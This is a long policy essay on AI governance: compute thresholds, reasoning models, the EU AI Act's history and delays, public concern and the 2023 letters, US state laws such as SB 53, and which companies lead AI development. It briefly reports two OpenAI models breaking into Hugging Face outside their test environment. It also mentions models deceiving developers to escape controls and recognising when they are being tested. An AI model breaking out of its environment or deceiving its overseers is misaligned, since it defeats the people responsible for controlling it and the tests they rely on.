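INTELLECT-1 used about a fifth of GPT-3's training compute and less than a thousandth of 10²⁶ operations. It scored 37.5 per cent on a broad test of knowledge, below the 45.3 per cent of a smaller Llama 2 model from the year before. Training a leading model in this decentralised way would still require a vast number of chips, and the chipmakers would have records of the sales. So far, decentralised training has done more to show that rules about single buildings are fragile than to produce dangerous models undetected.

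### Reasoning models

A second technical shift posed the biggest challenge to compute thresholds. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, the first reasoning model. Earlier gains had come mainly from training larger models on more text, but developers now began to use more computation after that training, both for reinforcement learning and each time somebody used the model.

A simple case shows why the second stage matters. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of programming problem on one attempt in ten, and a program can check the result. The chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds is

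1 − 0.9ⁿ

Ten attempts give a 65 per cent chance of success and thirty give 96 per cent, so the user can make a weak model fairly reliable without further training. Reasoning models usually use the extra computation on one long chain of thought, but the effect on regulation is the same, because a model's ability now depends partly on how much its user is willing to spend.

According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 was probably the first GPT model to use less training compute than its predecessor, because OpenAI focused on the later stage of training and used a smaller model. Rules that ranked models by training compute would have placed GPT-4.5 above GPT-5. Epoch AI also stopped estimating the training compute of reasoning models from their test scores, because computation used while answering also raises those scores. On its index of many benchmarks,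 the best models have gained 14 points a year since o1 appeared, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

Supporters of compute thresholds can reply, in part, that reasoning models still start from large language models and that Epoch AI expected the fall in training compute to be temporary. The compute used in leading training runs has continued to grow, and as of July 2026 the largest run that Epoch AI knew of, for Grok 4, had used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Almost every model near the frontier therefore still exceeds the European threshold. Training compute remains a good way to identify the most advanced developers, but it is no longer a good way to tell which of two leading models is more dangerous.

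Reasoning models may strengthen the original case for controlling chips. If a model's ability depends on how much computation it uses to answer, a country or criminal group with few chips gets less from a stolen model than its owner does. Even before reasoning models, Amazon had estimated that answering requests took 90 per cent of its AI computing. But that work is spread across millions of ordinary requests. A regulator who sees a data centre running at full capacity cannot tell whether a model there is solving homework problems or looking for software flaws, which only the company running the model is well placed to know.

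California and New York have kept the compute threshold and added a revenue test. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same revenue and compute thresholds. Revenue is a sensible sign of who can afford lawyers and safety staff, but a new laboratory could spend billions of its investors' money on training before it has sold anything. A large company could also stay outside these rules by distilling its models and keeping every training run below 10²⁶ operations, however much its customers later spend on running the models.

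## The European Union's 2021 draft AI law

The compute threshold in the EU's AI Act was a late addition. The European Commission's original proposal, published on 21 April 2021, sorted AI systems by their intended use and disregarded how developers trained them. This assumed that every AI system has a purpose its maker can specify in advance. GPT-3, which had been available to customers for ten months, had no such purpose. A researcher can drop a mistaken assumption in the next paper, but the EU's governments and Parliament took more than two and a half years to agree on how to correct this one.

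### Sorting AI by purpose

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021) set out four levels of risk.

| Level | Examples | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Social scoring by public authorities; subliminal manipulation that harms people | A ban |
| High | Screening job applicants; judging creditworthiness; safety parts of medical devices | Duties before and after sale |
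| Limited | Chatbots; fabricated images of real people | A duty to tell people that AI is involved |
| Minimal | Spam filters; video games | No new duties |

Most of the draft concerned high-risk systems. The provider of such a system, roughly the company that developed it or sold it under its own name, would have to assess its risks, check the training data, write technical documentation, make human oversight possible and register the system in a public EU database. The user, meaning the organisation that deployed the system, would have lighter duties.

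A system's risk level depended largely on its "intended purpose", and so on how its provider described it. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), a working copy of the draft with comments from Italy, defines this purpose as the use that the provider intends, including its specific context, as described in the instructions, advertising and technical documentation. In a comment on the definition, Italy asked whether a provider had to state a specific objective.

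### Expert advice and product-safety law

In 2018, the Commission appointed an expert group of 52 people from universities, companies and civil society. The group's ethics guidelines of April 2019 listed seven requirements for trustworthy AI, and several of them, including human oversight and data governance, became duties in the draft. The guidelines covered AI in general, but in a policy paper of February 2020 the Commission proposed binding rules only for high-risk applications, which would always include recruitment. A public consultation on that paper drew 1,215 responses. By the time it closed in June 2020, about two weeks after OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper, the Commission had largely settled on regulating uses of AI.

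The draft law took its procedures from EU product safety law. A company that sells lifts or toys in the EU checks them against legal safety requirements, keeps a technical file and attaches the CE mark. For some riskier products, an outside body must do the check. Under the draft, providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems, including hiring software, would check their own systems. Systems that identify people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features would need an outside assessor. AI inside a regulated product would go through that product's existing procedure.

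This approach suits a lift, because the manufacturer knows what people will do with it and can test it under load. It also suited the single-task AI systems of 2018. The Commission wanted the law to last, so it gave itself the power to add uses to the high-risk list without passing a new law. That power would help if people found a dangerous new use for AI, but not if a developer sold one model for thousands of uses.

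### Who would have answered for a hiring tool

The draft's definition of AI included software that generates "content", so it would have covered a language model whose developer sold access to it and described it only as a tool for working with text. The high-risk list included screening job applicants but not working with text in general, so the duties would have depended on how the model was later used.

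| What happens | Developer of the model | Hiring-software company | Employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A software company builds a screening product on the model and sells it | No high-risk duties | All the provider's duties | The user's duties: follow the instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs |
| The employer pastes applications into the developer's general chatbot | No high-risk duties | Not involved | Probably none |
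| The developer advertises the model for screening applicants | All the provider's duties | Not involved | The user's duties |

In the first case, the software company would have to show that the training data were relevant and representative, though it had never seen most of the data. The draft did not oblige the model's developer to help. If the model gave lower scores to applicants who had taken career breaks, the company might discover this through testing, but only the developer could retrain the underlying model.

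In the second case, probably nobody would have had the high-risk duties. Under the draft, a user who changed a system's purpose became a provider only if the system was already high-risk, and a general chatbot was not. A court might have interpreted the rules broadly enough to cover the employer, but little in the text supported that reading.

In the third case, the developer would take on the full set of duties if it said that its model could screen applicants. This creates a perverse incentive to avoid those duties by saying less about what the model is for.

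### The gap before ChatGPT

In August 2021 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, urged the Commission to make the draft law cover systems with many purposes, and gave GPT-3 as an example. In March 2022 the legal scholar Lilian Edwards argued that AI differs from the products the Commission used as its model, because it passes between many parties and its effects depend on the setting.

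The Council, in which national governments negotiate EU laws, had also noticed the gap, and its first response was to write it into the draft. On 29 November 2021, Slovenia, which was chairing the talks, circulated a compromise text, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021). A new article stated that general-purpose AI had no intended purpose within the meaning of the law, and that selling or using it should not trigger any of the law's requirements. Anyone who put such a system to a high-risk use would become its provider. In the hiring example, the employer with the chatbot would have been responsible for documenting a model that it could not inspect.

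The reason for the exemption was that a developer can hardly assess the risks of a use it has never heard of. Ignorance of the technology does not explain it, since the same document, written a year before ChatGPT, added text, video and images from "generative AI systems" to the explanation of what AI produces.

France took over the Council presidency and in May 2022 proposed applying some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that might end up in high-risk uses. The Council adopted a weaker version on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release. According to its press release, *Council of EU* (2022), certain requirements would apply to general-purpose AI only after the Commission had consulted, studied the likely effects and written a further legal act to specify how. A developer could avoid even these requirements by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions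 in good faith, so whether they applied still depended heavily on how the developer described its system.

### Rules for the model itself

Parliament abandoned that approach in the position it adopted on 14 June 2023. It added duties for developers of "foundation models", a term Stanford researchers had introduced in 2021 for models trained on broad data and adapted by others to many tasks. Developers would have to reduce foreseeable risks, examine their data sources, and test and document the model, however customers later used it. Developers of models that generate text or images would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material they had trained on.

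In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy objected to binding rules for developers of foundation models and proposed codes of conduct instead. They argued that the danger lies in how people apply AI, not in the technology. This was the best argument for the draft's original method of regulating AI by its use, and it works well for hiring. Using a model to reject a job applicant calls for stricter safeguards than using the same model to draft a birthday message. The argument works less well when a model has a flaw that every product built on it inherits, because dozens of software companies would each have to look for a fault that only the model's developer can repair. It also fails for abilities such as finding software flaws, which are dangerous in many customers' hands.

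Negotiators reached a deal on 9 December 2023 after three days of talks, according to the Council's account, reprinted by ChatGPT Is Eating the World as *Council of the EU summary of AI Act agreement* (2023). They kept the four levels and added separate rules for general-purpose models. All developers of these models must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models, which the law identifies mainly by training compute, must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

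These additions fix much of the problem in the hiring example. The software company can now demand information from the model's developer. An employer who gives a general chatbot a high-risk purpose still becomes its provider, as in the Slovenian text, but the developer has duties too. An employer with ten staff may still not know that pasting job applications into a chatbot makes it the provider.

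### The addition took effect first

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties were due to begin in stages. Those for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

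The high-risk rules, the centre of the 2021 draft, were delayed. They were due to apply to hiring software and most other stand-alone systems on 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, the AI Omnibus, an amendment, took effect and moved the start to 2 December 2027, according to Mondaq. For AI inside regulated products, the rules apply from 2 August 2028. In July 2026, the Commission was still drafting guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

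In December 2026, the developer of a language model has binding duties under the Act, but a company that sells an applicant-screening product built on that model has almost a year before the high-risk duties begin. If the new date holds, the high-risk duties will take effect for employers and software companies more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed them.

National governments, which have to enforce most of the high-risk rules, may be late even then. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would act as their single point of contact, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) described complaints about the pace and resourcing of the Commission's own enforcement, though the newsletter's publisher,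 the Future of Life Institute, had lobbied for rules on general-purpose AI from the start.

### Which parts of the draft survived

Much of the 2021 draft's structure remains, including the four risk levels and the system of checks borrowed from product safety. The duty to tell people that they are talking to a machine was a minor part of the draft, but it suits chatbots well and has applied since August 2026. Lawmakers have also kept the draft's method of banning specific uses. AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* explains that the Omnibus bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Both bans took effect on 2 December 2026.

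The draft assumes that a provider can state its system's purpose in advance. This still holds for a program that reads X-rays or controls a lift, but it no longer holds for general-purpose models. GPT-3 was already a product when the Commission published the draft in April 2021. However, the Commission had chosen its approach before OpenAI announced the model, and reconsidering it would have delayed a law that governments were waiting for.

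In *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance*, Reuel and Undheim (2024) pointed out that lawmakers could add rules for foundation models only because the Act was still being negotiated. If such models had become widespread after it became law, it might have been largely ineffective against them. The Slovenian text suggests that the result could have been worse, because a law agreed quickly in early 2022 might have explicitly exempted general-purpose AI. Reuel and Undheim therefore want binding minimum standards that governments revise often, instead of laws that stay unchanged for years.

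The Omnibus weakens part of their case, because it shows that the EU can amend the Act within a year. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, and it was law by the following July. However, the Omnibus mostly postponed companies' duties, which is politically easier than imposing new ones on a rich industry.

A related premise, that the risk of AI comes from the uses people choose for it, has held for hiring and credit but no longer covers every risk. 高 reports that in July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face on their own, outside their test environment. A list of intended purposes could not have included this, because nobody intended it. Brando Benifei, who had led Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU learned of the break-in from a company blog post. For almost a year, developers of the most capable models had been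 required to report serious incidents, but the Commission could not yet fine those that didn't.

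## When the public and governments would notice

The European Commission proposed its AI law 19 months before ChatGPT was released. Some of the people who worried most about advanced AI had expected governments not to propose such laws until it was too late. *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (Barnett 2023) called this premise "the assumption of an inattentive humanity" and argued that the events of 2023 had refuted it. But noticing a technology, worrying about it and passing a law on it are separate responses, and the premise may be wrong about one and right about another.

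### Who expected slow attention

The best-known statement of the premise is an essay of October 2017, "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence", by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It starts from an experiment of 1968, in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in forms. Of the students who sat alone, 75 per cent reported the smoke. If three students had each reacted as they would have alone, the chance that at least one reported it would have been

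1 − (1 − 0.75)³ ≈ 98 per cent

Somebody reported the smoke in only 38 per cent of the groups of three. Each student glanced at the others, saw them sitting calmly and decided that nothing was wrong. A fire alarm solves this problem because everyone hears it and knows that the others hear it too, so nobody looks foolish for getting up.

Yudkowsky argued that AI would never produce such a signal, because even experts can't tell how far away a breakthrough is. For example, Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, and the two of them flew in 1903. Yudkowsky also described asking a panel of leading AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were sure AI could not do within two years. After a silence, one said that no program would score 80 or 90 per cent on Winograd schemas. No program reached that score within the two years, but one did months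 later.

The essay itself predicts only that no event will make it common knowledge that the time to act has come, but Barnett read it as part of a larger view. Yudkowsky had said in a 2011 debate that he expected the final stage of progress to superintelligence to take "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". If AI stayed in small laboratories until those last weeks, the public would have nothing to notice beforehand.

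This expectation belonged to a vocal few, mostly around Yudkowsky's institute and the discussion site LessWrong. Stefan Schubert had criticised it in 2016 as "sleepwalk bias", the habit of imagining that people won't change course to avoid a foreseeable disaster. Grace, who also led the surveys of AI researchers, objected in 2021 that groups often correct themselves gradually, as a few people risk embarrassment and make it easier for the rest to follow. Open Philanthropy had the opposite worry in 2019, that its grant to CSET might bring regulation too early.

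Dafoe took neither side in his 2018 agenda. He wrote that leaders of governments and firms were already asking for guidance, while scholars were paying AI almost no attention. A footnote cites Yudkowsky's essay and adds the case of penicillin, which got a convincing demonstration and a major funder only about ten years after Fleming discovered it. But Dafoe also discussed Sputnik, the satellite the Soviet Union launched in 1957. American intelligence had known about Soviet progress and President Eisenhower tried to play the launch down, yet public alarm helped push the country into a space race. That precedent suggests the public might react to AI late, but strongly enough to overrule its leaders.

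Dafoe thought questions of mass politics would matter less if AGI came within ten years, presumably because a few developers and officials would then make the main decisions. That was a reasonable guess in 2018, but it now looks wrong. As of 2026, some forecasters expect AGI within about a year or two of his 2028 limit, yet the public has been involved since 2023.

Baobao Zhang and Dafoe also studied public opinion, in a January 2019 report based on a YouGov survey of 2,000 American adults from June 2018, eight months before GPT-2. Forty-one per cent supported developing AI and 22 per cent opposed it, while 82 per cent agreed that AI and robots need careful management. Asked about machines that could do almost all economically relevant work better than the typical human worker, 34 per cent expected the result to be harmful and 26 per cent expected it to be good. Twelve per cent chose the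 worst option, which mentioned possible human extinction. The median respondent saw a 54 per cent chance of such machines by 2028, far higher than the odds Dafoe reported from AI researchers, though the researchers had a stricter definition.

Survey answers like these take no effort to give, and many respondents had probably never thought about the subject before. Still, judging by the figures, the public seems not to have needed persuading that AI might be dangerous, but in 2018 it had no reason to think about AI at all.

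### When people noticed

GPT-3 did not provide that reason. As interest in it surged in July 2020, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the hype was "way too much". In September the *Guardian* ran an essay assembled from GPT-3's output. Interest outside the industry then faded. Most people could not easily try the model, since OpenAI approved each customer, and what they saw was mostly its best output, selected by other people.

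ChatGPT was free and needed no approval. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January 2023, two months after launch. *Diminishing Returns in Machine Learning*, an opinion essay from that spring, calls this the fastest growth of any web application up to then. According to the Pew Research Center, 58 per cent of American adults had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023, but only 14 per cent had used it. The share who had used it rose to 34 per cent by June 2025.

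Pew has also asked Americans several times whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally.

| Survey | More concerned | More excited |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 10% |

The December 2022 survey was conducted two weeks after ChatGPT came out, before most people had heard of it, so it serves as a second baseline. Concern hardly changed in the year after GPT-3 became generally available to developers. It then rose 14 points in under eight months and stayed there for two years, into 2025, which is too long for a passing scare.

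Pew asked about daily life, so its results include worries about jobs and privacy as well as fears of catastrophe. Monmouth University asked more directly whether people worried that intelligent machines might one day threaten humanity's existence. The share who were at least somewhat worried rose from 44 per cent in 2015 to 55 per cent in early 2023.

The premises that people would not notice and would not worry are therefore both "overtaken". The surveys of 2015 and 2018 suggest that the premise about worry was already wrong when people first relied on it, since concern was substantial before ChatGPT increased it.

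### The letters and the summit

On 22 March 2023, eight days after GPT-4's release, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. No leading lab paused. Elon Musk, who had also signed, founded an AI company that year.

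A second statement followed on 30 May 2023, from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. Its one sentence said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Because it proposed no policy, people who disagreed about policy could sign it. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited researchers in the field. The statement was probably the nearest thing to a fire alarm that AI has had, and legislators who mentioned extinction could now cite the people building the technology.

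Governments responded within months. Altman testified to the US Senate in May, seven companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House in July, and President Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October. Two days later the British government opened a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

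The declaration was not binding, but the summit left two lasting institutions. Britain used the summit to launch the AI Safety Institute, which investigated Claude Mythos 5 in 2026. The summit also commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*, a regular review of the evidence. Its co-lead author, Stephen Clare, compares it to the reports of the UN's climate panel. More than 30 countries and international organisations back the report, according to Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance* (2026).

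Attention also went to the technology of the moment. A reader of *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* quoted a summit participant who had heard almost no discussion of agents and thought this was because agents still worked poorly. The participant compared this to regulators' failure to see what GPT-3 implied until ChatGPT appeared. Three years later, agents were the main concern of the institute that the summit had launched.

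### The dispute over pessimism

Barnett published his essay on the day the summit opened. He pointed out that governments had begun to act while AI was still nearly harmless and had tiny economic effects, so they would probably do more as it grew more powerful. He gave a 60 to 90 per cent chance that before 2035 the United States would adopt rules with sensible requirements for detecting deception by the most powerful models. Because he expected regulation anyway, he wanted people worried about AI to put less effort into public campaigns and more into making the rules good. He warned against repeating the mistakes of a 1998 American copyright law, which banned bypassing copy protection even when the copying was legal and may have discouraged research on cryptography.

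The replies on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people who work on AI risk discuss it, disagreed about why pessimists had misjudged governments:

- JWS blamed the libertarian politics of the San Francisco Bay Area, where many of them lived, and the belief that AI would arrive too fast for governments to matter.
- SammyDMartin, who had predicted strong responses to crises in 2020, thought they had mistaken ignorance for incapacity. The danger had been obvious to them in 2021, so when officials did nothing, they concluded that officials couldn't act. The officials had simply not seen the evidence.
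- Ulrik Horn suspected that the pessimists' own community had caused much of the change, through years of funding and advice. SiebeRozendal agreed and thought this work had made it easier for Bengio and Hinton to speak out.
- Harrison Durland accepted that the news should change some minds, but wanted to know how often political talk of this kind had led to action. He feared that governments would delay the rules, water them down and move on to the next crisis.
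- Greg Colbourn was alarmed that the summit had not even considered a moratorium.

Horn's point matters for the verdict because a forecast of inattention can fail because people who feared inattention worked to prevent it. The evidence is mixed. China regulated recommendation algorithms in March 2022 and the EU drafted its Act, both with little prompting from people worried about extinction, so governments had their own reasons to regulate AI. Biden's order, which required developers to report very large training runs, reflects those people's ideas much more clearly.

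Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, and Nate Soares, who leads Yudkowsky's institute, compared their reactions in *How much to update on recent AI governance moves?*. Habryka had become more hopeful. He thought society might slow AI almost by accident, as it slows building and medicine, and he now saw perhaps ten more years than he had counted on. He did not expect laboratories to change much within a year but thought they might within two or three.

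Soares said that the news had roughly doubled humanity's chances, "from ~0% to ~0%". He compared it to the Uranium Committee, the slow, underfunded body that the US government set up in 1939 and that eventually led to the Manhattan Project. Governments had taken a first step, but such steps only sometimes lead to more. Agencies usually take decades to move from requiring paperwork to stopping an activity, and sometimes do so only after a disaster. Soares also thought that rules based on computing power might fail once a new method changed how much of it developers needed. Habryka replied that tests of what models can do would hold up better, and Soares agreed. They turned out to be largely right within a year, when reasoning models appeared.

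Another argument concerned what had made governments pay attention. For about five years, people in AI policy had advised against talking about extinction in public, for fear of looking ridiculous. Habryka and OliviaJ discussed this advice in *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*. OliviaJ, who worked on policy in Washington, had heard of a congressional office that took someone less seriously for raising the subject. Habryka suggested that policy began to move only when people ignored the advice and published the letters of 2023, and that they could have done so at least a year earlier. He cited the interest that Bill Gates, Musk and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had taken around 2015. OliviaJ doubted that anyone could have spoken so openly before ChatGPT without the backlash people feared, and Habryka conceded that this was possible.

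The polls support OliviaJ's view. GPT-3 was public for two and a half years without changing public concern, and the letters came only after millions of people had used ChatGPT. But nobody tried a letter signed by the heads of the leading laboratories in 2021, so Habryka's version remains untested. The advice to keep quiet also had a drawback that polls can't measure, since a politician who hears only about modest risks has little reason to consider strong measures.

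### From attention to law

Durland's fear began to come true in 2024. In September, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and to be able to shut the models down. In January 2025, on his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Biden's order.

The next month France hosted the third summit in the Bletchley series, dropping "safety" from the title and calling it the AI Action Summit. The US vice-president, JD Vance, told delegates that he was "not here this morning to talk about AI safety" but about opportunity, and he warned that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry. About 60 countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. Within days Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security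 Institute.

Governments made this turn as they came to see AI more as a source of growth and national power. Public opinion does not explain it, because the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI was 51 per cent six months before Paris and 50 per cent four months after. The pessimists had mostly worried that nobody would pay attention, and had said less about governments paying close attention and drawing the opposite conclusion to theirs. Soares did include a government-led race among his possibilities, though, and Dafoe's Sputnik example points the same way.

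In the United States, lawmaking moved to the states. Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop it. California passed SB 53 that September. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act will require similar frameworks, and incident reports within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois went further in July 2026 and will require annual independent audits from 2028.

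These laws are binding, and they cover some of what the pessimists thought legislators would never understand. Under SB 53, a developer must report a model that deceives it to escape its controls, if this happens outside a test and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. This partly fulfils Barnett's prediction, though SB 53 doesn't prescribe how a developer should look for deception. SammyDMartin was also right that governments would take the subject seriously enough to build tests for it. But Barnett dismissed the possibility that superficial tests would reassure people, which is harder to dismiss when models can recognise that they are being tested.

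The state laws mostly require disclosure. A developer that publishes its framework, follows it and reports its incidents can train any model it likes. SB 1047 would have imposed a general duty of care, but SB 53 instead requires developers to describe their own precautions. The EU has stronger formal powers, since the Commission can restrict access to a model, but it has had them only since August 2026. No government has limited how capable a model a company may build. Leading training runs have kept growing, and the extra decade that Habryka hoped for has not appeared.

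Barnett's advice has therefore held up less well than his diagnosis. He expected plenty of regulation and worried about its quality, but politicians have since vetoed, revoked or postponed several of the most important rules. Elite opinion may have changed more than the laws have. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares describes a friend who helped draft SB 1047 and was surprised in 2025 by how many prominent people would endorse a book about extinction from AI. Soares thought the bill's modest demands had weakened the message, because people who truly expected everyone to die would be unlikely to ask for annual reports.

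The pessimists were wrong to expect no serious law before a disaster, but so far they have been right that governments would not restrain AI development itself. Barnett could reply that he described a trend, and that rules will tighten as AI's effects grow. This would require AI to progress slowly enough for legislatures to keep up, which is less certain than when he wrote because there were signs in 2026 that AI was speeding up its own development.

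The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, gave that reason for urgency on 30 November 2026, when he warned that AI might soon pass a tipping point and improve itself without human direction. A head of government now states in public a fear that policy staff in Washington had once avoided mentioning. Burnham called on all nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks. But he indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, which a parliamentary committee had asked for in September. The Uranium Committee had become the Manhattan Project in less than three years, but three years after the Bletchley summit Britain was again asking other countries for a declaration and had no AI law of its own.

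## Who was expected to lead AI development

Burnham addressed his appeal to governments, but private companies build the most capable models. Between 2017 and 2021 it was less clear who would build them, and governance researchers had to guess in order to decide whom to advise. Four expectations appear in what they and official bodies wrote:

- Companies that already held a lot of user data would pull ahead.
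- China's supply of data about its citizens would give it an edge.
- Universities would stay near the frontier.
- Governments would take over the research once AI looked strategic.

Few people held all four, and Dafoe raised the second and fourth mainly as questions.

### Counting the projects

In *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, Baum (2017) tried to list every active project to build AGI. He found 45, mostly in universities and companies, and all the larger ones were in the United States or an allied country. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) listed 72. Most of the increase came from a wider search, which showed that at least 70 projects had already existed in 2017. From 2017 to 2020, university projects fell from 21 to 15 and private company projects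 rose from 32 to 39. The United States had 32 projects and China had 5.

Fitzgerald and colleagues put 53 of the 72 projects in their two smallest classes, roughly 15 full-time staff or fewer. Their 2020 survey suggested that policymakers concentrate on the largest projects. The four largest were OpenAI, DeepMind and two academic brain-simulation projects in Lausanne, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project. DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014, and OpenAI went on to build two of today's three leading families of models. The Human Brain Project ended in 2023 and Blue Brain in 2024, and neither produced AGI.

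However, the survey's method had a serious gap because counting declared ambitions misses groups that approach general AI by improving products such as translators or shopping assistants. The survey included projects in deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, only if their stated goal was to build AGI, since deep learning would otherwise have dominated the results. Fitzgerald and colleagues excluded Google Brain, Google's other large AI group, because it focused on narrow AI. Yet in 2017 Google researchers, several of them at Google Brain, had designed the transformer, the type of network used in GPT-2 and nearly every large language model since. The survey team also searched Alibaba and Amazon carefully and found no AGI project at either. Alibaba now develops Qwen, one of the main Chinese model families.

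### Why private user data lost value

Dafoe thought a few firms could end up with most of the value from AI, because customers' data improve a product and the better product attracts more customers. This cycle does occur in web search, where a company learns from each click which result somebody wanted and its competitors don't have access to that data.

Training a language model doesn't depend on customers in the same way, because the model learns by predicting the next word, which is already in the text. Most of GPT-3's training text came from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation's free copy of much of the public web. Brown and colleagues added pages linked from Reddit, two collections of books and English Wikipedia. A start-up with no users could gather much the same material. A large company could add its customers' emails, but this would bring legal trouble, and models sometimes repeat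 their training text to strangers. Records of what people bought or clicked on are of little use for teaching a model to translate a contract or write a program.

Once several developers could obtain enough text, the scarce inputs were computing power and the people who knew how to use it. A large training run uses thousands of chips together for weeks or months. Some chips fail along the way, so engineers build software that recovers quickly from faults. A single bad setting can waste millions of dollars, so they test their choices on small models first. Even a company with a billion users would have had to hire a team with these skills if it didn't already have one.

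OpenAI's rise depended on money and computing power. It began in 2015 as a non-profit with no product or customers. In 2019 it set up a for-profit arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft, which also built the computers for its later models. After ChatGPT, revenue and new investment paid for more computing power, which produced better models and attracted more customers. By Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion in annualised revenue by July 2026.

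Fitzgerald and colleagues had looked for this cycle, in which long-term work on AGI makes money along the way, and called it "AGI profit-R&D synergy". They found only hints of it in 2020. Dafoe had also mentioned that AI services are expensive to develop and cheap to provide, which favours large firms. High development costs explain the present concentration better than customer data does. The claim that services are cheap to provide fits less well, since a reasoning model can use a great deal of computation on a single answer.

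The premise that incumbents would win because of their user data is therefore "overtaken", but data have since regained some of their value. OpenAI now trains on consumers' ChatGPT conversations unless they opt out. Developers pay specialists to write training examples, and in 2024 Google agreed to pay Reddit for access to its users' posts. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Data Crunch* (2026) argues that data remain essential for the first stage of training and for making a model good at particular tasks. If public text stops being enough, companies with many users may gain the advantage that people in 2018 expected them to have.

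### Google's recovery and Anthropic's start

Google is the best test of the data premise, because it had more user data than almost anyone. It also had the transformer, DeepMind and its own AI chips, and it had built capable chatbots before ChatGPT without releasing them to the public. In December 2022, the *New York Times* reported that Google's managers had declared a "code red". Google announced its Bard chatbot in February 2023. Bard's advertisement contained a factual error, and the parent company's market value then fell by about $100 billion in one day. That April, Google merged Google Brain, which the 2020 survey had set aside, with DeepMind, one of the survey's four largest projects. The merged laboratory released the first Gemini models in December.

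Google caught up, but this does little to support the premise that user data would determine who led. The company also had the money, chips and researchers it needed, and it could offer its models to people who already used its search engine and phones. A much smaller organisation had got ahead even though Google already had its user data.

Anthropic shows that a newcomer needed little besides skill and money. Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues founded the company in 2021 after leaving OpenAI. The founders included Jack Clark and Tom Brown, first author on the GPT-3 paper. They had no customers, but they knew how to train large models, and Amazon and Google later invested billions of dollars.

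Anthropic's founding also undermines the hope in Fitzgerald and colleagues' 2020 survey that a dangerous race might be avoidable. They based this hope on finding that 38 of the 72 projects said they wanted to benefit humanity and that many shared staff or research. OpenAI and Anthropic have similar stated aims and a shared history, but they compete fiercely. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they disagreed with it about safety, and a group that considers itself more careful than its rivals has a reason to want to stay ahead of them.

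The table gives the position in late 2026.

| Developer | Origin | Many users' data at the start? | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Former OpenAI staff, 2021 | No | Claude Fable 5.2 holds the record on Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks |
| OpenAI | Non-profit, 2015 | No | GPT-6.2 Astra is roughly level with it |
| Google | Search company | Yes | Gemini 4 is the third leading American model |
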